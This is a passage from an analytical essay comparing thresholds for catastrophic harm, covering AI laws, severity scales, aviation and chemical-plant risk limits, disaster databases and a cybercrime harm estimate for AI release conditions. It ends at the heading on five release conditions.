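The levels get further apart as they rise. Level 3 starts at 35 times as many deaths as level 2, and level 6 at about 143 times as many as level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues set the upper limit of each level by multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the previous two), starting from 21, and rounding the result. Level 1 ends at about 20 deaths (rounded from 21), level 2 at about 700 (21 × 34 = 714), and level 3 at about 40,000 (21 × 34 × 55 = 39,270).

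They spaced the levels this way because the effects of AI can cascade through society, so a local incident might grow into a global one. That is a reason for wide gaps that keep widening, but many sequences have such gaps. They chose the starting point to give levels of a practical size, so the boundary at 700 deaths is about as arbitrary as California's threshold of 50.

The scale also has indicators for job losses, the economy, the environment and social disruption. Level 3, for example, includes widespread rioting or 200,000 people out of work for at least a year.

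Some of the figures look like misprints. At $10 million per death, level 4 would start at $400 billion, not the printed $40 billion. Only the dollar figure seems wrong, because the number of jobs lost at level 4 is about 300 per death, as at the lower levels. Hurricane Katrina, listed as an example of level 3, did more than $100 billion of damage, which would put it in level 4 on the printed figure. The jobs figure for level 5 is 15,000, which is far lower than the figure for level 3, while the pattern would give about a billion. The rate of $10 million per death can't apply at level 6, though, because 500 million deaths would come to $5,000 trillion, more than everything in the world is worth.

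### Where on the scale a catastrophe starts

Someone using this scale still has to decide which levels count as catastrophic. The word appears only in the name of level 6, but most definitions in earlier sections start much lower. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion both fall in level 2, along with a plane crash. OpenAI's "thousands" of people would be level 3. Its "hundreds of billions" of dollars, taken as $200 billion, would be level 4 as printed, but level 3 if level 4 really starts at $400 billion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "catastrophic" only for harm to about 800 million people, so its definition would start at level 6.

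People who disagree about the word "catastrophic" could still agree on the level of a particular event. A government could attach different duties to different levels, perhaps incident reports from level 1 and emergency planning from level 3. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly suggest that high enough risk levels could trigger closer monitoring, compulsory safeguards or a halt to deployment.

However, a scale with several levels doesn't help much in applying a cut-off unless the cut-off falls on a boundary between levels. Level 2 runs from 20 to 700 deaths, so an official in California who learned that a possible accident was "level 2" wouldn't know whether it was above the state's threshold. Wide levels suit rough forecasts better than laws with exact thresholds, because an assessor who can't tell whether an accident would kill 100 people or 400 can still choose a level.

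Deployment context affects the result mainly through likelihood. Assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a tenfold range. A table combines this with the severity level to give a risk level from 0 to 9. Suppose a chat service has a one-in-50 chance per year of contributing to an event that kills 60 people, and a grid tool has a one-in-50,000 chance. The severity level is 2 in both cases, but the risk level is 5 for the chat service and 2 for the grid tool. Assessors must also record the intended uses, the safeguards and the period they are considering, because the same probability means something different over five years than over one.

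A scale with several levels still needs a counting rule. Wisakanto and colleagues give a $20 million theft as an example of level 1. Each of the 60 such thefts discussed in the section on California would be level 1, but together they would total $1.2 billion, which is level 2. Their method allows for this by asking assessors to consider "accrual", or small harms that add up to a large one. The level then depends on whether the assessor describes one theft or all 60, so two careful assessors could rate the same system differently.

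The method also relies heavily on judgment. The tool is designed to be cautious, so it uses the highest well-supported estimate when team members still disagree after discussing their reasons. The published version was an early spreadsheet, and user testing had only begun.

### What each threshold implies about lives and money

SB 53 implies an exchange rate of $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, and OpenAI's definition implies roughly $100 million, as calculated in earlier sections. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, whose threshold was 100 people or $1 billion, implied $10 million, the same as most of the six levels. The top level of the scale in MIT FutureTech's expert survey, described in the first section, implies only $100,000.

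US agencies make this kind of comparison openly when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the "value of a statistical life", which measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $135 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $13.5 million. The Department of Transportation set it between $13 million and $14 million for 2023 and 2024.

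At $13.5 million per death, 51 deaths are equivalent to about $690 million, so SB 53's threshold for money is somewhat harder to reach than its threshold for people. The difference is much larger for OpenAI, whose threshold for money is about seven times the $27 billion equivalent of 2,000 deaths. On the MIT scale, the threshold for money is easier to reach, because a million deaths are equivalent to $13.5 trillion, 135 times the $100 billion that reaches the same level. Hurricane Katrina's property damage would put it in the top level, alongside events that kill a million people.

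Serious injuries make the comparison for SB 53 more lopsided. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be equivalent to about $69 million in damage. That incident would meet the law's threshold for people, but one that destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

No law has to weigh the two equally. Legislators might want a higher threshold for money because insurance can pay to replace a building, or because $1 billion is meant to stand for widespread disruption. The value of a statistical life also comes from choices about small risks, which may be a poor guide to how people feel about a disaster that kills thousands at once. But whether or not anyone intended the ratio, it determines which threshold a growing disaster reaches first. A disaster reaches the threshold for money first if it does more damage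 per casualty than the ratio, and the threshold for people first if it does less.

Suppose an accident does $15 million of damage for each person it kills and seriously injures nobody else.

| Definition | Implied rate per person | Threshold the accident reaches first |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $20 million | People, at 51 deaths and $765 million |
| First RAISE Act | $10 million | Money, at 67 deaths and $1 billion |
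| OpenAI, taking 2,000 people and $200 billion | $100 million | People, at 2,000 deaths and $30 billion |
| Level 3 of the six-level scale | $10 million | Money, at 467 deaths and $7 billion |
| Top level of the MIT scale | $100,000 | Money, at 6,667 deaths and $100 billion |

The exchange rate matters for a single threshold because deployments differ in the kind of harm they tend to do. An AI system that runs payments could lose billions of dollars without killing anyone, whereas one that sets drug doses in hospitals could kill hundreds of people and damage almost no property. A high exchange rate, like OpenAI's, makes the threshold relatively lenient for the payment system, and a low one makes it relatively lenient for the hospital system. Whoever sets the threshold's two numbers therefore also decides how the two systems rank, even though both face the same threshold.

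### Which harms to grade, and whether each field needs its own scale

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends graded scales for loss of life, property damage and economic disruption, with brackets such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100. It lists many more harms that could be measured, including privacy breaches, discrimination, threats to human rights, damage to democratic norms and loss of trust in society. It defines intolerable risks broadly enough to cover all of these, whether they come from a single disaster or build up slowly.

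However, most of the thresholds it proposes have no numbers. A model crosses the weapons threshold when it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as textbooks and the internet. It crosses the jobs threshold when it could displace "a substantial number" of jobs without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups of people with no means to live on. The discrimination threshold comes closest to having a figure. The Berkeley researchers note that the disparity is typically minimal when one group's rate of good outcomes is between 0.8 and 1.2 times another's, and they suggest that a group of more than 5,000 people could count as large.

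They think regulators need both general thresholds and ones for particular fields, partly because people can judge severity more reliably on a scale made for one sector or type of harm. They also think some sectors should tolerate less risk. A model with a very low risk of leaking private data might still be unsuitable for health records or voter information, though acceptable elsewhere.

Neither reason requires a catastrophe to mean something different in each field. A hospital could grade medication errors on its own detailed scale and still report how many people an error might kill. A regulator could then compare that number with one from a power company. Lower tolerance for leaks of health records means accepting a smaller probability of the same leak. The Berkeley researchers also mention differences in wealth between countries, which are a stronger reason, as the first section explained.

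The Berkeley researchers cite a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University as an example of severity scales. But *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which introduced the taxonomy, left severity and spread to future work. Hoffmann and Frase wanted to help people classify incidents consistently. Their framework defines an AI harm as requiring someone or something that was harmed, an actual or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behavior and the harm. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.

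One framework divides harms into tangible ones, which an outsider can observe and verify, and intangible ones. The tangible harms are injury and death, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The intangible ones include discrimination, loss of privacy, violations of rights and harm to democratic norms. Dutch tax officials using a risk prediction system wrongly accused thousands of families of welfare fraud, which caused both kinds of harm. The families' resulting debts were tangible, and the system's tendency to single out immigrant families was intangible.

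Hoffmann and Frase are more willing than most to let users adapt the categories. A vehicle maintenance depot, for instance, could count lost time as a tangible harm, because a delay might leave vehicles unavailable for a mission. Hoffmann and Frase ask only that users write down their definitions so others can compare results. This flexibility works well for research, where people study incidents for different purposes, but a law that lets each company choose its own categories would have the same weakness as the EU's flexible risk tiers.

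Others have since added the missing levels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate reported incidents on a severity scale derived from Georgetown's categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* now covers 13 kinds of harm at five levels each, from negligible to catastrophic. The project acknowledges that the tracker leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, because it rates one incident at a time.

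### Harms without a natural unit

A ruling party could use AI to monitor its opponents, predict protests and quietly prevent any real election in a country of 50 million people. If nobody died, no property was damaged and the economy grew, this would fall below every threshold measured in deaths or dollars, even though many people would think it worse than an accident that killed 51 people.

The six-level scale doesn't handle this case well either. Its indicator for social disruption refers to riots, martial law and the breakdown of states, but a successful dictatorship might have very little disorder. Elsewhere, Wisakanto and colleagues give "unprecedented levels of social control and oppression" as an example of level 5. That treats oppression as equivalent to at least 3.5 million deaths, and it isn't clear how much oppression, in how many countries, would qualify.

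People usually grade such harms in words. On MIT FutureTech's scale, the top level for democracy is global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in", meaning that people can no longer remove an authoritarian government. The *Risk consequence guidance table* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency grades lost access to public services partly by whether the loss is reversible. Officials can apply descriptions like these without putting a price on the harm, but they may well disagree on how to apply them.

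The main objection to including intangible harms is that they are hard to measure on a common scale. Hoffmann and Frase's experience of classifying about 100 incidents offers some support for this. Their annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish soccer match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional harm. Definitions of harm also depend partly on local laws and customs, so a threshold for lost rights might be harder to apply across countries than a threshold for deaths.

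Researchers who build numerical risk models often leave out harms such as algorithmic bias and job losses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats both as outside its scope and concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and some kinds of loss of control.

But the objection treats two problems as one. The first is detecting the harm and measuring its size, which is much harder for some harms than for others. Hoffmann and Frase found that bias, misinformation and violations of rights were relatively easy to identify, even though they are intangible. Officials could count how many people lost the vote and for how many years. That count would be an incomplete measure of lost political freedom, as a death count is of a disaster.

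The objection is much stronger for the second problem, which is how to compare lost rights with lost lives. I doubt anyone could defend a claim that 10 million people losing the vote for four years is equivalent to 700 deaths, or to 7,000.

 A single scale has to make such comparisons whenever it puts both kinds of harm at the same level.

A threshold can cover different kinds of harm without converting them into a common unit. Under SB 53, either deaths or property damage can already meet the threshold, and a legislature could add a third criterion for political harm, such as the cancellation of a national election or the loss of voting rights by more than a million people. Choosing a million would still imply some view of how bad that loss is compared with 50 deaths, but nobody would have to make the comparison to apply the rule. It would be harder to decide whether an AI system had contributed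 materially to the political harm, because governments can cancel elections without AI.

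## Fixed lines in aviation, hazardous industry and disaster statistics

Aircraft regulators, chemical plant inspectors and compilers of disaster statistics applied fixed thresholds of harm to very different settings long before anyone regulated AI. Some are set in deaths, as few as two, and others in dollars, as much as a billion.

### Catastrophic failures in aviation

An equipment failure on an airliner counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the airplane. This definition comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice to manufacturers on how to show that an airplane's systems are safe. The definition is the same for a jet with 20 seats and a jet with 500, and there is no higher class for failures that would kill hundreds.

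The FAA allows each class of failure a different frequency.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries, much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people outside the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
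| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion |

In the hazardous class, a "small number" of deaths can presumably only mean one, since two would be catastrophic.

California's threshold for people harmed is about 25 times the FAA's threshold of two deaths. A rule that banned anything capable of causing two deaths would ban every airliner, because any airliner can crash. The threshold works in aviation because the FAA asks how often each failure would happen.

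That frequency depends partly on how an airline uses the airplane. To find the average probability per hour, engineers divide the number of failures they expect over the working lives of all airplanes of one type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. In practice, they usually divide the probability for a typical flight by the flight's length. Suppose a landing gear fault, catastrophic on flights of any length, has a one-in-500-million chance of destroying the airplane at each landing. That is one in a billion per hour on a type that makes two-hour flights, which is right at the limit, and one in 5 billion per hour on a type that makes ten-hour flights, which is well within it.

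The size of the fleet then determines how many catastrophes to expect. The fleets below are hypothetical, and each airplane flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years.

| | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 50 | 5,000 |
| Total flight hours | 3.75 million | 375 million |
| Expected events from one type of failure at the limit | 0.00375 | 0.375 |
| Expected events from 100 such types of failure | 0.375 | 37.5 |

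The limit protects a passenger on either fleet equally well, but it doesn't cap the total number of crashes. The FAA calls the one-in-a-billion level "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the whole life of all airplanes of that type. The large fleet may not meet that description, because an average of 0.375 events implies about a 31% chance of at least one. The FAA may also accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit, which would raise the average to about 1.1. A manufacturer that hopes to sell thousands of airplanes would therefore need a failure rate below the limit to meet the description.

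British regulators arrived at the one-in-a-billion limit in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They had no practical way to check that all possible failures together stayed below that rate, so they assumed an airplane had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. Although the 100 was a guess, the regulators started from actual accidents and explained their reasoning, which California's legislature did not do for its figure of 50 people.

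In addition to the numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, so designers need backups. If experience shows that a failure does happen, a calculation showing that it is unlikely isn't enough.

### Fifty deaths at a hazardous site

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets a risk criterion for chemical plants and similar sites. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The resemblance to California's figure may be a coincidence. California counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and it uses its figure to define a catastrophe, whereas HSE uses its figure in a risk threshold.

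HSE based its limit on a judgment about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements at the site, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The limit therefore reflects what one government was willing to accept in one place. It has lasted, and in June 2025 HSE was moving its framework for tolerable risk to new web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

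HSE developed the criterion using a graph called a frequency-fatality curve, or FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how many times a year accidents kill N or more people. An accident that kills 100 people also counts as one that kills at least ten, so the curve never rises from left to right.

The 50-death criterion is a single point on this graph. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, advice to inspectors that the agency has since withdrawn, treats it as part of a sloping line. (COMAH stands for Control of Major Accident Hazards, the British rules for sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and ALARP for "as low as reasonably practicable".) On the usual logarithmic scales the line has a slope of −1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. In symbols, the limit is

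F(N) = 0.01 / N

where F is the highest tolerable frequency per year. That gives one in 1,000 for ten or more deaths, one in 5,000 for 50, and one in 100,000 for 1,000. The slope matters because the single point treats all accidents above 50 deaths alike. A one-in-6,000 yearly chance of 5,000 deaths would satisfy the 50-death criterion, but it is more than 80 times the limit on the sloping line.

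Suppose a company builds two identical plants, one in a remote area and one beside a housing estate. Each plant could release toxic gas in three ways.

| Release | Frequency per year | Deaths at the remote plant | Deaths beside the housing estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 in 4,000 | 4 | 60 |
| Large | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 400 |

The remote plant's curve has three steps. For one death or more, all three releases count, and their combined frequency is about one in 790. For two to four deaths, only the medium and large releases count, at about one in 3,700. From five to 20 deaths, only the large release counts, at one in 50,000. The curve ends there, short of 50 deaths, and is far below the limit throughout.

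The plant beside the housing estate has the same steps at the same heights, but they extend much further to the right. The middle step reaches 60 deaths, so the frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more people is about one in 3,700, which is above the limit. The company can operate the first plant but has to change the second, although the plants and the criterion are identical.

HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* makes the same distinction, noting that identical installations in different surroundings have the same hazard but different consequences. Inspectors expect a company to combine the distance a hazard can reach with data on the people living and working within that distance. For toxic gas, the company must also consider wind direction and the width of the cloud. Many companies were reluctant to provide casualty figures because the reports go on a public register.

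Companies can give a range instead of an exact number, such as 20 to 100 deaths or 100 to 500. HSE warns that they may be tempted to choose the lower range, reporting an estimate of 50 to 150 deaths as "20 to 100". That range includes figures both below and above 50, as does the second level of Wisakanto and colleagues' scale.

Even when a risk is below the limit, the company must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit, unless the risk is low enough to be "broadly acceptable". The withdrawn guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that companies might have to spend up to ten times the benefit. If a new valve would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over its life, the benefit is £330,000, and a company near the limit might have to pay up to £3.3 million for it. A small difference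 in the estimated frequency therefore matters less than under a rule with no duties below the limit. Under the same guidance, inspectors were not to force companies to reduce a risk only because many people might die at once, so the 50-death criterion is weaker in practice than it looks.

HSE warned that the criterion is meant for major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium. This is a serious objection to using one risk threshold for every setting, but a weaker one to using one magnitude threshold. The one-in-5,000 frequency is the part that may not transfer, since it came from a decision about industry on Canvey Island.

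The risk HSE tolerates can differ even around the same plant. For members of the public on whom an existing activity imposes a risk, the upper limit is a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year. But HSE generally advises against building new homes where that chance is above one in 100,000, because refusing permission costs much less than altering a plant or moving people who already live there.

The criterion also specifies which risks to add together. It applies to a "single major industrial activity", which HSE defines as one whose risk is assessed as a whole, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, or an entire pipeline. A company with two units on the same site, each with a one-in-6,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people, would exceed the limit, because the site's total risk is about one in 3,000. However, the criterion doesn't limit the combined risk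 of separate sites. If Britain had 1,000 sites exactly at the limit, it could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about once every five years.

### Which events enter a disaster database

Statisticians use thresholds to decide which events to record, usually after the damage has happened. The Emergency Events Database, or EM-DAT, is a large international example. Researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium launched it in 1988, and it holds more than 27,000 records going back to 1900, according to EM-DAT (2023). Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event needs to meet at least one of three conditions:

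- At least ten people are dead or missing.
- At least 100 people are affected, injured or homeless.
- Someone calls for international assistance or declares an emergency.

The researchers can also use secondary criteria, such as whether an event was the worst disaster in its region, mainly for old events with poor data.

These criteria stand in for a definition that depends much more on context. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* defines a disaster as an event that overwhelms local capacity, so that people have to ask for outside help. A flood that kills ten people may not overwhelm Tokyo, but it could easily overwhelm a small island. EM-DAT records both floods because researchers can count deaths the same way in both places, while judging local capacity would require a separate investigation for each of thousands of events. The third criterion restores some context by letting people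 on the spot say that they can't cope.

PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* argues that EM-DAT's thresholds of ten and 100 are arbitrary and exclude some real disasters. If lightning killed nine people in a village of 90, and the village managed with help from nearby, EM-DAT would leave the event out, even though a tenth of the population had died. The article adds that governments often have political reasons for declaring an emergency, and that frequent small disasters can do more total damage than the large ones in the database. This last point also applies to California's single-incident rule, which excludes separate $20 million thefts no matter how many there are.

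EM-DAT has no monetary threshold, so it avoids having to compare a rich country's losses with a poor country's. The heatwave blackout from earlier sections, in which a mistaken command led to 60 deaths, could count as a technological disaster, but the deliberate poisoning that killed 60 would not, because EM-DAT excludes conflict, violence and terrorism.

### A billion dollars over time

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and climate agency, kept a list of US weather and climate disasters since 1980, based only on whether they had cost at least $1 billion. At first NOAA used each year's own prices, which made recent disasters look larger simply because prices had risen. In 2011 it began adjusting past losses for inflation, so older events could join the list later. If prices double in 25 years, this adjustment turns a storm that cost $600 million at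 the start into a $1.2 billion disaster by the end, whereas SB 53 does not adjust for inflation.

Adjusting for inflation doesn't account for growth in the amount of property a storm can destroy. Suppose a hurricane hit a stretch of coast with 5,000 homes and did $150,000 of damage to each, in today's prices, for a total of $750 million. If developers then built another 5,000 homes there, an identical hurricane would do $1.5 billion of damage, and only the second hurricane would be on the list.

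This is a problem if the list is used to tell whether storms are getting stronger, but not if it is used to measure how much harm they do, since twice as many ruined homes is a larger disaster. If the coast still has 5,000 homes but each has become twice as expensive, a dollar threshold has the same weakness over time that it has between rich and poor cities, because the same destruction counts as a larger loss when homes are more expensive.

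Fox Weather's *Billion-dollar disaster database gets new life with Climate Central* reports that listed disasters rose from an average of about three a year in the 1980s to nearly 20 a year in the last decade. Pielke (2024) argued in *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”* that NOAA was wrong to present such increases as partly a result of climate change. He held that economic losses can't show that the climate has changed and that researchers should use climate data instead. He also argued that NOAA had not published enough information for anyone to check its numbers.

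Pielke's best example for designing a threshold is Hurricane Idalia, which hit Florida in 2023. Insured losses had reached about $310 million by mid-November. NOAA's National Hurricane Center had traditionally doubled insured losses to estimate total damage, which would give about $620 million. But by December, NOAA's billion-dollar list put Idalia at $3.6 billion, about 12 times the insured losses, and Pielke could find no explanation. Some of the gap may come from indirect costs such as business interruption, which the list partly includes. Whatever the reason, the choice of method determined whether Idalia passed the $1 billion threshold.

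Pielke also compared versions of the list and found that between December 2022 and July 2023, NOAA added ten past events and removed three without documenting why. An inflation adjustment should raise every past loss by the same percentage, but most rose by 4.5% to 6%, nine rose by 6.6% to 145%, and one fell by about 75%. The number of disasters costing $1 billion to $2 billion was fairly steady until 2007 and then jumped in 2008, which he took as a sign that NOAA had changed its methods. These criticisms are good reasons to want the data and methods published, though they don't prove that any particular estimate is wrong.

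Revkin published NOAA's reply in *NOAA responds to peer reviewed critique*. The agency was also considering a response in the same journal. He took the reply to mean that outside criticism would lead to updates. Fix (2025) answered more harshly in *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters*, which opens with Pielke's claim that losses per disaster, as a share of the economy, have fallen by about 80% since 1980.

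This 80% figure is hard to interpret because the threshold has shrunk relative to the economy. American output has roughly tripled since 1980 after inflation, so a $1 billion disaster is now about a third as large a share of it. The list now includes many disasters that would have been too small, relative to the economy, to qualify in 1980. They raise the count and lower the average loss per disaster, so the fixed threshold could explain much of the fall even if disasters of every relative size were as common as before. Any list of AI incidents above $1 billion would eventually have the same problem.

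The list has also moved from a government agency to a nonprofit. NOAA retired it in a notice dated 8 May, with no updates beyond 2024 (*Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, 2025). Climate Central (2025) relaunched it on 22 October. Econbrowser's *Circumventing the Trump Administration’s Data Suppression* (2025) shows the new series in 2025 dollars, so the inflation adjustment has continued. Climate Central hired Adam Smith, who had helped to create the original list at NOAA, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Private Sector Revives Climate Disaster Database After Federal Tracking Was Halted* (2026). EM-DAT also lost its US government funding in early 2025, but its staff were still updating it in November 2026. A legal threshold that relied on a public agency's damage estimates could become hard to apply if the agency stopped producing them.

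Climate Central counted 23 billion-dollar weather disasters in the United States in 2025, with total damage of $115 billion. That is about one every 16 days, so $1 billion of damage from American weather is almost routine. This makes it harder to defend $1 billion as the point where damage becomes catastrophic in itself. A single AI failure that did that much damage would be far more unusual, though, and an event can deserve attention because its cause is new.

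### A billion dollars in a large and a small economy

The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so $1 billion is about 18 minutes of its output. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, produces roughly $60 million a year, so $1 billion is more than 16 years of its output.

Tuvalu might not have $1 billion of property to damage. If its buildings, roads and equipment are worth four times its yearly output, they come to about $240 million. An AI failure that destroyed all of them would still fall far below SB 53's threshold for property damage, even though few people would consider it minor.

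Setting the threshold as a share of national output also works badly across economies of very different sizes. A threshold of $1 billion in the United States is about 0.003% of output, and the same share in Tuvalu would be $2,000. A threshold of 10% would be a sensible $6 million in Tuvalu but $3 trillion in the United States, which would exclude every disaster on the billion-dollar list. A legislature could instead count damage that exceeds either $1 billion or 10% of a country's yearly output, which would set the threshold at $6 million in Tuvalu and keep it at $1 billion in the United States.

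EM-DAT's approach may be simpler. A threshold based on how many people lose their homes, or go without water or power for a month, doesn't depend on what their property is worth. Adding emergency declarations would cover places too small to reach any of the numbers, although a government could avoid the threshold by not declaring an emergency.

A threshold in deaths doesn't have this problem, since it counts deaths the same way in every country. Losing 51 people would be a much greater loss to Tuvalu than to the United States, because they would be about 0.5% of Tuvalu's population, equivalent to more than a million Americans. But most people would probably not want a law to treat a life as worth more or less depending on the population of the person's country.

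### What carries over to AI

Aviation and hazardous industry both support keeping the amount of harm fixed and letting the estimated frequency vary with the setting. However, the FAA limits that frequency per hour of use, while HSE limits it per site per year, and an AI regulator would have to choose between them.

Suppose a chat service handles a billion requests a year and a grid tool issues 10,000 commands. If each request or command could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 50 people, the chat service could cause an average of one such event a year and the grid tool one every 100,000 years. If each deployment instead had to meet HSE's limit of one in 5,000 per year, the average chance would have to be below one in 5 trillion per request for the chat service and one in 50 million per command for the grid tool. The yearly limit seems more suitable because it requires a heavily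 used service to be safer per use. HSE's warning still applies, so a regulator shouldn't simply adopt the one-in-5,000 figure.

Either limit requires a defined system. An airplane type has an approved design, and its manufacturer must reconsider the safety assessment after any modification. A chemical plant has a boundary, but an AI model may have thousands of customers who connect it to different tools. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case struggled to work out what "internal" deployment included.

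A regulator would also need to count exposure. Airlines record flight hours, and HSE can ask how many people live near a plant. A provider can count requests to its own service, but it can't count the uses of a model people have downloaded.

The lack of accident records is probably harder to overcome. Concorde's regulators could start from a known rate of severe accidents, but no comparable record exists for AI disasters that kill 50 people. Testing can't easily replace that record, since nobody can run a system for billions of hours before releasing it. Aviation engineers solve this problem by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If a system fails only when two parts fail in the same flight hour, and their chances of failing are one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, the chance of both failing is one in a billion.

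This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. When a manufacturer can't show that they are, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic. A company might use one copy of a model to send commands to a power grid and a second copy to check them. Because both copies have the same training, they might well make the same mistake, so the company couldn't multiply their error rates. By aviation's standards it would need a different kind of safeguard, such as a mechanical limit on what any command could do.

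All these methods are also meant for accidents. The FAA leaves sabotage out of its guidance, and HSE's figure concerns accidents at industrial sites. Attackers, unlike worn airplane parts, search for weak points. A criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards can use it repeatedly and tell others, so the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to the future. This suggests that aviation's methods would suit the mistaken blackout much better than the poisoning, yet SB 53 mostly covers deliberate misuse and excludes such accidents.

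The FAA doesn't always require probability estimates. It considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots and mechanics make mistakes, so it asks manufacturers to show that crews will notice a problem and have time to deal with it. It also exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rules because too many different things can lead to an evacuation. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could similarly require a grid tool to have a manual override and a limit on how many homes one command can disconnect.

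## Comparing one dollar limit across ways of releasing a model

Chemical companies estimate a risk and compare it with a limit chosen in advance. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that AI companies use such limits less directly. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, such as a certain rise in the probability that cybercriminals do a given amount of damage. It would then work out which model abilities would push the risk past that limit and use those abilities as its capability thresholds. Its release decisions would still depend mainly on the capability thresholds.

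They gave several reasons for starting with risk. Companies have a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk they find is acceptable, and choosing a limit beforehand makes this harder. A risk threshold can also express very different dangers in one unit, so a company is less likely to spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while tolerating a much larger risk from biological weapons. And regulators who set such a limit can leave companies to find cheaper or better safeguards.

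The main problem is that the risk is extremely hard to estimate, as Koessler and colleagues concede. There are few past incidents, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company could also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still found little research estimating the risk from frontier AI.

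Anterola and colleagues tried to make such an estimate for cyberattacks in July 2026. They took the $1 billion figure from state law and asked which release conditions would keep the harm from a very capable model below it.

### From attack attempts to dollars

Their calculation extends the formula in the first section. For each pathway, meaning one type of attack by one type of attacker, they subtract the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that happens with it, and then add up the pathways:

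ΔE[H] = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

They then adjust the result for the release condition:

E[H, r] = s × ΔE[H]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N, P and h | As in the first section: attempts per year, probability of success, and harm per success (here in dollars) |
| 0 and 1 | Without AI and with AI |
| ΔE[H] | Extra expected harm per year because of AI, if anyone can use the model through a public interface |
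| r | The release condition |
| s | The exposure factor, which is the extra harm under r divided by the extra harm under public access |

The no-AI baseline comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. According to Anterola and colleagues, the paper reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals, and figures for worldwide spending on cybersecurity. The total leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

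Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten pathways in five tiers of attacker skill, then assumed how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For stolen online accounts, for example, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They assumed AI would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of those would succeed, adding $19.2 billion.

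| Attackers | Average harm per successful attack | Yearly harm without AI | Extra yearly harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, least skilled | $10,000 to $20,000 | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Tier 2 | $250,000 to $550,000 | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Tier 3 | $4 million | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Tier 4 | $50 million to $500 million | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Tier 5, comparable to national governments | $3 billion to $10 billion | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
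| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

### Five release conditions

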